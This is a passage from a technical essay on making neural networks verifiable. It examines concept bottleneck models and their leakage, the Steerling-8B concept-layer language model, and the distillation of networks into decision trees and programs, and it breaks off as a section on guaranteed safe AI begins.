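A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of human-named concepts, such as "black cap" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee, and then computes its answer from that list. The concepts act like the named columns of tabular data, which images and sentences lack. If these models performed as well as ordinary networks, engineers could write requirements about the concepts and perhaps prove that the models meet them.

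### From photograph to concepts to answer

In symbols, the model is *x* → *c* → *y*. A network *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores *c*, usually between 0 and 1. A simpler function *f*, often linear, turns the scores into the answer *y*. Training requires examples that come with both the right answer and the right concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, give the usual objective as a sum of two losses:

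total loss = error in the answer + λ × average error in the concepts.

In joint training, engineers minimise both losses together, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. They can also train *g* and *f* separately. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts rather than from *g*'s estimates.

Suppose a model distinguishes robins from bullfinches using three concepts, and its linear part computes

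robin = 4 × red breast − 2 × black cap − 2 × thick bill

bullfinch = 2 × red breast + 2 × black cap + 2 × thick bill.

Someone photographs a bullfinch with its head in shadow, and the network misses the cap.

| Concept | Score | Adds to robin | Adds to bullfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| Black cap | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Thick bill | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 2.6 |

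The model answers "robin". A birdwatcher who reads the table can see that the black-cap score is wrong and change it from 0.1 to 1. The robin total then falls to 1.0, the bullfinch total rises to 4.4, and the model correctly answers "bullfinch". Researchers call such a correction an intervention. A birdwatcher couldn't do this with an ordinary image classifier, because nobody knows of an internal number that stands for the cap.

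Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their name in 2020 and tested them on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts, and on identifying 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the concept models did about as well as a standard network. On the birds, jointly trained models reached about 80% accuracy, two or three percentage points below the standard network, and independently trained models reached about 76%. Intervening on the X-ray models by supplying the true values of two concepts cut their error by roughly a quarter.

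These losses are about as small as the loss for ProtoPNet, which compares photographs with stored patches. Whether they stay small on other tasks depends on the list of concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards whatever the list leaves out. Birds are a favourable case because ornithologists have spent centuries working out which features separate species.

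### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose two species both have black caps and differ only in tail length, which isn't on the list of concepts. The concepts can't separate the two species, but joint training still rewards the network for separating them. The network can do so by giving short-tailed birds a black-cap score of 0.92 and long-tailed birds a score of 0.98. Both scores are close enough to 1 that the concept loss hardly changes. The linear part can then compute 100 × black cap − 95, which is −3 for short-tailed birds and +3 for long-tailed ones.

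The explanation on the screen shows the black cap as the basis for the prediction, when the model actually relied on the tail. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. If a birdwatcher sets the score to exactly 1, the total becomes +5, so the model classifies every such bird as long-tailed.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained a network on images of 4s and 5s to predict two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They then used those two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. A 7 and an 8 are both neither a 4 nor a 5, so scores that reflected only those two concepts would have been useless, but the predictions were clearly better than chance. The decimal values of the scores carried information about the digit's shape beyond whether it was a 4 or a 5.

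The bird data has a related problem. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so a crow counted as having black wings even if its wings were out of view. A network can predict these labels by recognising the species first and inferring the wing colour from it, although the concepts are supposed to explain how the network identified the species. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined which pixels affected the concept scores and often found no sensible match with the part of the bird that the concept named.

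The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the model computes its answer. In the example, 0.92 and 0.98 both become 1, which removes the hidden message. The model can then no longer tell the two species apart, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. With a long list of concepts, a network could still encode a message by getting an unimportant concept wrong, although the concept loss would penalise that more heavily than a change in the decimals.

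Another remedy leaves the list incomplete and adds a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that *f* can use alongside the concepts. The side channel can then carry the tail openly. This recovers accuracy, but nothing prevents *f* from relying on the side channel for the whole prediction. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a concept model for language whose side channel is trained to contain no information about the named concepts, which is meant to limit this reliance.

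Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector of several numbers, so that "red breast" can record a shade or a pattern. Gao and colleagues say this makes the model more expressive while keeping the final step linear. A person can still switch a concept on or off but can't read the numbers inside it, and a vector can leak more information than a single score. All these remedies trade accuracy against clarity, and an engineer who needs the stated reason to be the real one would have to choose rounded scores and accept lower accuracy.

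### Concepts labelled by another model

Concept bottleneck models also require an expert to label every concept on thousands of training images, and few fields have such labels. Many recent designs therefore get their labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. An engineer can ask it whether the object in a picture is orange, or measure how closely its internal representation of the picture matches its representation of a phrase naming the concept. A separate language model can supply the list of concepts.

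Debole and colleagues report that models built this way match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary concept models on the final task, but that their concepts can be substantially worse. This should worry anyone who wants explanations, because if the concepts are wrong more often and the answers are still right, the answers presumably depend on something other than what the concepts' names describe.

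In their own method, an expert labels the concepts in a small number of images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts in every other image from the labelled images that lie near it in the vision-language model's representation. It also measures the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps in deciding what to label next. On four datasets, this gave more accurate concepts than relying on the vision-language model alone, even when the expert labelled only 1% of the data.

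Using a vision-language model to obtain the concepts makes interpretable models easier to build but probably harder to verify. That model processes every new image, so the step from the image *x* to the concepts *c* now contains a large general-purpose network that its users didn't train.

### A language model with a concept layer

The most ambitious concept model so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model whose weights Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, fills in the one where its prediction is most certain, and repeats this until the block is full, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right.

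No one had concept labels for a trillion tokens of text, so the team generated them automatically. A language model tagged 44 million short passages. Software grouped the tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named each remaining cluster. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

Human annotators who saw only a concept's most typical words found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts less than 3. So the machine names clusters well, at least when the words share a recognisable idea.

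The labels on individual passages are weaker. When the labelling model assigned concepts to passages outside its training data, another language model rated the concepts' relevance at 2.94 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5 where 2 means the concept is minimally present. People tended to give slightly higher ratings in matched samples.

The concept module sits just before the model's output layer. At that point, an ordinary transformer has a list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state *h*. In Steerling it contains 4,096 numbers. The module writes it as a sum of three parts:

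*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Every concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, its direction. The named part multiplies each named concept's direction by that concept's score, between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. The unnamed part does the same with concepts that emerged during training without labels. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each candidate token splits in the same way:

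score of token = named contribution + unnamed contribution + remainder's contribution.

It is also possible to split the named contribution further, into one number per concept, just as in the table for the bullfinch.

The split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but that alone means little, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left of *h* after subtracting the other two parts. Someone could choose thirty thousand random directions in any language model, call them concepts and get an equally exact split. And unless someone intervenes, Steerling's output layer receives the same *h* as it would without the module.

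The split is informative only if training makes the remainder small and makes each named concept's score reflect that concept. To achieve this, the team used a concept loss that compares the scores with the labels for each passage. Another loss trains the unnamed part to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave unexplained, and a third penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Later in training, the team also dropped the remainder at random 30% of the time so that the model couldn't depend on it too heavily.

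*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested that design on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the remainder after the model without one scored about 31% and the model with one about 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation in which guessing gets 25%.

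Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports that removing the remainder after training has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the poor results of the model trained without a remainder from the start, but Steerling-8B had already learned to work with one before it was removed.

### How much passes through concepts with names

The number of concepts in Steerling varies from about 33,000 to about 135,000 depending on what one counts.

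| Kind of concept | Number |
|---|---|
| Topics and other content | about 33,606 |
| Tone | about 80 |
| References to demographic groups | 38 |
| Relevant to alignment | 8 |
| All named concepts | 33,732 |
| Unnamed concepts | 101,196 |
| Named and unnamed together | 134,928 |

Madsen and colleagues sometimes give 33,732 as the number of content concepts alone, but their breakdown shows that this figure includes the other kinds of named concepts. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

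The team measures how much of a prediction the concepts explain by adding the absolute values of the named and unnamed contributions, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all three. This share averaged 87.6% before the model was trained to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards. The release post gives a similar figure, over 84%.

The 88% figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. The average share from named concepts alone can't be higher than that, but the figure doesn't show how much lower it is. If the named concepts contribute +1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones +6 and the remainder −1, the measure is 7/8, or 0.875. If the named and unnamed contributions are swapped, it is still 0.875, yet a person could follow most of the reason for the second prediction and very little of the reason for the first.

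I would expect it to lie well below.

The named concepts are mostly topics, and a topic only partly determines the next word in a sentence. "Marine biology" can make "whale" more likely than "invoice", but it can't determine whether the word should be "whale" or "whales", or whether the sentence needs a "not". The model must get the grammar and logic from something else, probably the unnamed concepts, since they are trained to capture whatever the named ones miss.

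Researchers can name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company looks at which words an unnamed concept promotes most strongly. But the design was supposed to make this kind of after-the-fact interpretation unnecessary.

Leakage is a risk here too, as one of the team's experiments shows. During training, the team often fed the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own estimates. In small test runs, they compared continuing to do this half the time with phasing it out completely. Benchmark scores were the same. But when another language model rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, the average levelled off near 2.6 out of 5 with the labels phased out and rose to about 3.7 with them kept. The model could therefore predict text equally well using concepts that matched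 their names less closely.

The finished model scores 3.81 on this measure. However, the overlap between its named and unnamed parts, which should be low, rose from 1.546 to 2.863 when it was trained to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues say that a concept called "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, in which case its name would be incomplete even though its numerical contribution was right. They also say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable.

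A concept's contribution is part of the token's score, so it does affect the output, but the size of the named contributions and the accuracy of the names are in doubt. A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* was therefore partly right to worry that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions.

As a practical test, the team intervened on 72 randomly chosen concepts, pushing the model towards each one, and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

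| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, early model | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pushing the concept, early model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Pushing the concept, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Pushing a concept makes it more prominent in the text than prompting for it does, but the text gets worse, so the combined scores are about equal. Pushing is also cruder than correcting the black cap, because it adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in several transformer layers, and the effect passes through the opaque part of the network before it reaches the readable part.

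### What the concept layer costs

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that doesn't grow as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training models of many sizes with and without the concept module, in both left-to-right and diffusion versions, and fitting curves for how prediction error falls as training compute rises.

As compute increased, error fell faster in the concept models than in ordinary ones, so the concept models' disadvantage did not grow with scale. For left-to-right models, error was proportional to compute to the power −0.060 without the concept module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. If these trends continued, concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the module accounts for about 89%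 of the parameters in their smallest model and only 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept models are therefore unusually poor, which makes the later improvement look steep.

This is decent evidence that the performance penalty doesn't grow over the range they tested. But that range is narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The compute budgets compared run from 6 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22, roughly 250 times the largest budget. A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted Steerling's error fairly well, 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But the team compared Steerling with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept module, so the results don't show how much the module affects performance at that size.

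Those other models each used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The averages below are percentages across seven benchmarks for the base models and six harder benchmarks for the instruction-following versions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
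| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version is about 11% below the average of the others, which fits the paper's claim of "approximately 10%". The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, is about 26% below. LLaDA may be the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it leads by 10 points in the first column and 21 in the second. Part of the gap is due to factors other than interpretability, since Steerling had less compute and its main training run included little mathematics and code.

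Guide Labs designed the model, chose the measures of interpretability and ran the tests. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that the field has no shared benchmark for concept-based designs, and that building concepts into a model doesn't show that the model represents them. The weights are public, so outsiders can at least check the measurements.

Steerling performs far below frontier models. The table compares it only with small models released between 2023 and early 2025. Its base version solves 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while leading models solved more than 90% in 2024. Kimi K2, the open model with a trillion parameters, is about 125 times as large as Steerling. The scaling results suggest that a larger interpretable model is worth trying, but until someone builds one, the equal-performance premise fails for frontier AI.

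### What a proof about a concept model covers

Concept models do make requirements easier to state. In the bird example, the bullfinch score minus the robin score is

−2 × red breast + 4 × black cap + 4 × thick bill.

If the black-cap score is at least 0.6, the difference is smallest when the red-breast score is 1 and the thick-bill score is 0, and it is still at least +0.4. This short calculation proves that the model ranks "bullfinch" higher whatever the other scores are. If *f* were a tree ensemble instead of a linear formula, tools such as VoTE and Veritas could search for the proof.

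What the proof establishes is this:

*For every photograph x: if g gives x a black-cap score of at least 0.6, the model prefers "bullfinch" to "robin".*

What the birdwatcher wants is this:

*For every photograph x: if x shows a bird with a black cap, the model prefers "bullfinch" to "robin".*

The second follows from the first only if *g* recognises every black cap, and "shows a black cap" is no easier to define in pixels than "shows a pedestrian". The network *g* is also about as large as the classifier it replaces. A verifier can check that *g*'s scores stay steady when a photograph changes slightly, but this check has the same limits on size, input range and accuracy as it does for any other image network. So concept models are an interpretable competitor on some tasks, but they are verifiable only from the concepts onwards.

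The condition that the concepts are right is hard to meet. If each of 112 bird concepts were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right in only about 3% of photographs. The condition is much easier to meet when a proof depends on only one or two concepts, but attackers can target those concepts. Sinha and colleagues showed in 2022 that small changes to an image can add or erase concepts without changing the final answer.

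In 2024 Mangal and colleagues combined concepts with formal verification. They designed a language for writing requirements on image classifiers in terms of concepts, and used the vision-language model CLIP to define those concepts mathematically. They could then check requirements on a ResNet classifier efficiently. But the check covers only the network's internal features, so the step from pixels to features remains unproved. The check also depends on how CLIP represents each concept.

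For some uses, a person can check the concepts that the proof takes as given. A radiologist can look at an X-ray, confirm or correct ten concepts, and then rely on a proved rule for the grade. The guarantee holds for that patient as long as the radiologist is right about the concepts. This works much less well for Steerling, which can have 160 active concepts at every token position. A 500-token answer could involve 80,000 concept scores, most of them for concepts without names.

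In Steerling, even the step from concepts to output is hard to prove anything about. Suppose a developer wants to show that a certain word can never be the model's top prediction while a certain concept is off. The contributions from named and unnamed concepts are bounded, because every concept score lies between 0 and 1 and only a few concepts are active. The remainder has no such limit, and to bound it a verifier would have to analyze all 32 transformer layers that produce *h*, for every prompt in the set.

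Guide Labs suggests that developers could suppress unwanted concepts directly instead of training a model on thousands of safety examples. One way to do this is to subtract a known amount from the score of every word that the concept promotes. It is trivial to prove that the subtraction happens, but the model can still output one of these words if its score is high enough, and it can express the same idea in words that the concept doesn't promote.

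## Can a neural network be distilled into a tree or program that can be verified?

Engineers can train a simpler model to imitate a network instead of building concepts into the network itself. Researchers call this distillation, with the network as the teacher and the simpler model as the student. The student's fidelity is how often its output matches the teacher's. If the student is a small decision tree or a short program, a verifier can often prove or disprove a claim about it in seconds.

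People distill a neural network to explain it, to replace it, or to prove something about it. These aims are easy to confuse because the training procedure is the same for all three, and people tend to judge the result by its fidelity whatever the aim.

### What 99% fidelity leaves open

Suppose a lender's neural network decides who gets a loan, and an engineer distils it into a tree. The lender requires that nobody with debts above 60,000 gets a loan. The engineer compares the two models on 10,000 past applicants.

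| Debts | Applicants | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60,000 | 9,900 | approves 7,000, rejects 2,900 | makes the same decisions |
| Above 60,000 | 100 | approves all | rejects all |

The tree's fidelity to the network is 99%. A verifier correctly proves that the tree meets the requirement for every possible applicant. But the network violated it for all 100 applicants to whom the requirement applied, so the proof doesn't protect any applicants if the lender keeps using the network.

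The network can break the requirement only where the two models disagree, so it does so for at most about 1% of applicants like these. But the engineer could have learned that without a tree or a proof, by checking the network's decisions on the 10,000 applicants. Even if the tree had matched the network on every applicant in the test, the network could still break the requirement on the next one.

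The proof becomes useful if the lender deploys the tree, or if someone bounds how far the network's score can differ from the tree's for every input. If the tree's score is at least +1 for some group of applicants, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.4 within that group, the network's score is at least +0.6. But to prove the 0.4 bound, the engineer has to verify the network, which distillation was supposed to avoid.

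The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity, which is agreement between two models on a finite set of points, from equivalence, which is agreement on every input. It cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard.

A tree that gives the same answers as a network may not explain how the network reaches them. If low incomes and certain postcodes usually go together, the network may rely on the postcode and the tree on the income, and they will still agree about nearly everyone. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, found that models can make the same predictions even when different parts of the input produced them.

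A tree meant to replace a network may not need to match it closely, because it can make different choices and perform just as well. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distilled a network that switches connections in an electricity grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree and the network agreed on the best action in only 78.3% of test states, but agreement rose to 99.9% when the top three choices counted. Neither figure measures how well the grid runs under the tree, which determines whether the tree is good enough.

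### Soft decision trees

Researchers have extracted trees from neural networks since the 1990s. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a kind of tree that can be trained like a network. Each branching point computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each class, and the answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

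The tree learns from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities, which carry extra information. If the teacher gives an untidy digit a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 28% chance of being an 8, the tree learns that the two look alike. This helps because only a small part of the training data reaches each lower branch.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree | Teacher |
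|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Capital letters, described by numerical attributes | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On the digits, distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made four times as many mistakes as the neural network it was distilled from. The tree was about as accurate as the forest of 2,000 ordinary trees that Zhou and Feng tested. On the letters, distillation closed only a sixth of the gap.

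Frosst and Hinton wanted explanations rather than proofs. Their tree explains how it classified a digit with a path of up to eight tests, each of which assigns weights to 784 pixels. Some tests are readable when their weights are drawn as images. For example, one test separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where a stroke would close the 3. Most of the interest in verification has since moved to control tasks, where distilling a network into a tree loses much less performance.

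### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled networks into trees specifically in order to prove things about the trees. Their networks had learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Their algorithm, VIPER, works like this:

1. Let the network play several games, and record each state of the game along with the action the network chose.
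2. Train a tree on these records, with more weight on states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these to the records, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake ends up in states the network never visited, so the original records don't show how to recover. The weight in the second step is the difference between the reward the network predicts and the reward it predicts after the worst available action. In the video game Pong, these might be 10 and 9.9 when the ball is far away, and 10 and 9 when it is about to arrive, so the second state gets ten times the weight. Weighting states this way makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while an earlier method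 that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

| Task | Size of tree | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | how far each of five game states can change before the action does | under 3 seconds each |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | the player never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | the pole stays up for ten time steps | 1.5 seconds |
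| Pole on a cart held in place | 3 nodes, with a formula at each leaf | the system settles after any small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |

The proofs about the pole use simplified equations of motion. The verifier Reluplex, applied to a network that played Pong from the same seven variables as the tree, took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

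In simplified Pong, the player faces a wall instead of an opponent. To prove that the game never ends, Bastani and colleagues tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but the verifier found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed this, and the proof then succeeded.

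The teacher network did not have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues point out that it may have had others, but they had no way to find out. The proof therefore supports using the repaired tree but establishes nothing about the network.

For Atari Pong, the teacher took the screen image as input, while the tree took numbers such as the ball's position and speed. Something has to extract those numbers from the image, and the proof does not cover that step. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that recent interpretable methods for such games likewise assume a separate neural network that finds the objects. It also notes that VIPER's trees often have too many nodes for a person to follow, so they can be verifiable without being interpretable.

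### Students that are safer than their teacher

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues distilled networks into tree ensembles for larger tasks. In Beluga, a task from Airbus, aircraft parts arrive in one order and a factory needs them in another, so the controller stores some in racks and must never fill every rack. In another task, a small robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles.

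To prove that a controller never reaches an unsafe state, the method groups states according to which conditions on a list are true. For each pair of groups, it uses Veritas, the tree verifier from the first section, to check whether the controller can move from some state in one to some state in the other. If no chain of groups leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the controller is safe. If a chain exists but no real run follows it, the method adds conditions and tries again. Veritas accepts only upper and lower limits on single variables, so the method expresses a constraint such as "y is 3 more than x" by adding trees that subtract a large penalty from the score of any input that violates it.

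Fidelity was close to 100% on almost every task except Beluga. The ensembles were nearly always faster to verify than their teacher networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some ensembles took seconds to verify when the check on the network had not finished after 12 hours. Marabou, the tool used to verify the networks, dates from 2019, and newer tools might narrow the gap. Jain and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles often offer a better trade-off between quality and verifiability wherever full verification is realistic, but they say this needs much more testing.

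One of the robot's teachers was unsafe because it could drive the robot into a wall directly ahead. Its students turned away at the last step, and the verifier proved them safe. Nothing in the training rewarded this difference, and Jain and colleagues call it a coincidence. The proof applied only to the students, so anyone who relied on it to deploy the teacher would have put an unsafe robot into service.

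### Converting a network exactly

If the tree or program matches the network on every input, any proof about one applies to the other. A tree that matches exactly always exists for a ReLU network that chooses among a few actions. The tree can test the sign of each unit's input in turn, after which each action's score is a linear function of the network's input, and then compare the scores.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with one hidden unit, ReLU(*x*), and three actions with scores of 0.001, 0 and ReLU(*x*). If *x* is at most 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the network picks action 1. If *x* is positive, the network picks action 1 when *x* is at most 0.001 and action 3 when *x* is larger. The equivalent tree has two tests and three leaves.

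A naive conversion doubles the number of leaves with every unit, so 32 units would give about 4.3 billion leaves before the tree compares the actions. But many of these leaves may be empty. If the network has two inputs, each unit in its first layer divides the plane of inputs with a line, and 32 lines can make at most 529 pieces. This limit rises quickly with more inputs.

| Inputs | Most regions that one layer of 32 units can create |
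|---|---|
| 2 | 529 |
| 4 | 41,449 |
| 32 or more | 4,294,967,296 |

Chang and colleagues keep the tree small by using a linear program before each split to check whether inputs can fall on both sides, and branching only if they can. For a fixed number of input variables, layers and actions, the tree's size then grows polynomially with layer width. However, the exponent is roughly the number of input variables times the number of layers, so the method is unsuitable for images.

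They tested it on a car that has to climb a hill (two state variables) and on the pole and cart (four). Every conversion took less than a minute. With the tree, verification was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. The proof also holds for the network, apart from the rounding errors described earlier, so the network can stay in use.

But even a small tree can take too long to verify. To check a controller exactly over many time steps, the verifier needs a copy of it for each step. For a car controller with only one hidden unit, the check took more than 60,000 seconds once it went past 38 steps for the network or 64 steps for its three-leaf tree. For the pole, no check beyond ten steps finished. A less exact method, which encloses the reachable states in a box every step or two, could handle longer periods.

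*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that extracts a tree from a network in polynomial time if the network's internal signals linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. The algorithm makes a tree easier to find, but doesn't guarantee that a small one exists.

### Why control tasks are favourable

All three premises of the argument for verifiable models come close to holding in these control tasks. The trees perform about as well as the networks, proofs are often quick, and requirements such as "the paddle never misses the ball" are easy to write as formulas over positions and speeds. But each state consists of a few named quantities, so these tasks still use tabular data. VIPER's main contribution is a good way to train the tree by having it imitate a finished network. An earlier method that trained a tree without such a network reached only about half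 the maximum reward on the pole and cart after 200,000 attempts.

A student that works on images can test pixels directly, which lowers its accuracy, or take features from another network, which the proof then doesn't cover. A student can lose accuracy even when it has few inputs. In Frosst and Hinton's test, each capital letter was described by a short list of numerical attributes, and the tree was still 15 points less accurate than its teachers. Trees also get larger as control tasks get more intricate. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned 4% less reward than the network, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it.

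### From networks to code

A program can use loops and arithmetic, so it may be short where the equivalent tree would be huge. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then records the states of the network's memory as it runs. On simple tasks these states form tight clusters, and MIPS labels each cluster with a few bits or whole numbers. The network is then equivalent to a lookup table that gives the next memory state for each current state and input, and MIPS searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table.

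When a network adds binary numbers, its memory forms four clusters, one for each combination of the sum's current digit and the carry. The program MIPS extracts is ordinary column addition. At each position, it takes the two input digits and the previous carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues proved in the verification language Dafny that this program correctly adds any binary numbers, not only those in the test set, but they had to write the proof by hand.

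MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network could learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from the same period, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, and failed at addition in every base from 3 to 7. It also found no program for finding the most common number in a list, because the network tracked this with a continuous quantity that doesn't form clusters.

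Addition is also an unusually convenient case for proof, because it has a short specification and programmers already know how to write an adder. Extracting a program would be more valuable for a task nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a pedestrian, but such tasks usually also lack a specification to check the program against.

Two papers from 2026 extend this work to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer to make programs easy to extract. Each attention head learns to copy a single number from an earlier position, and each small subnetwork combines two numbers. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, that MIPS can't represent. But their program for binary addition was only 99% accurate,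 while MIPS's is provably correct.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small GPT-2-style transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their first step produces a program that behaves exactly like the model, provided that layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear component. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this program had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that seemed not to matter, leaving three lines that count the characters and pick the largest count.

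The short program isn't guaranteed to be equivalent to the model. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs. As with the trees, the exact version is enormous, so the readable one is an approximation. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks, and for nine of 14 artificial languages, where the model also worked on inputs longer than those in its training. It failed for every model that didn't work on longer inputs.

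### Language models as teachers

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think parts of the model might be. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces individual attention heads with short programs. The less closely a program matches the head it replaces, the worse the language model's predictions get. Describing a whole language model in code remains a goal for later research.

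Other researchers distil only a narrow skill. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models trained to sort text into two classes, for example to recognise promotional text messages. Across six tasks, the rules agreed with the original classifier 93.3% of the time on average. The rules use concept scores that another trained model assigns to the text, so a proof about the rules would not cover that model.

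*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) avoids this problem by staying with tables. It asks a language model for rules about a dataset with named columns, then uses statistics to arrange them into a decision tree. The result is an ordinary tree that a verifier can check, but trees were already a good choice for this task.

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model supervises a system by reading reports on its condition, and a decision tree gradually takes over. The tree tests the same thresholds as the language model's instructions, so a person can print and audit it. It acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If no trusted rule covers a report, the language model decides, so a proof about the tree could cover only the routine cases.

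## Can the guarantee be about the system instead of the model?

Certified training, concept layers and distillation all change or replace a model to produce one that engineers can prove something about. Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate checker. The model proposes an action, a plan or a program, which takes effect only after the checker confirms that it meets a requirement. The proof concerns the proposal and its effects, so the size of the network hardly matters.

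*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of proposals of this kind "guaranteed safe AI". Each involves proving that an AI system's effects are acceptable relative to a mathematical model of the world.

### World model, specification and verifier

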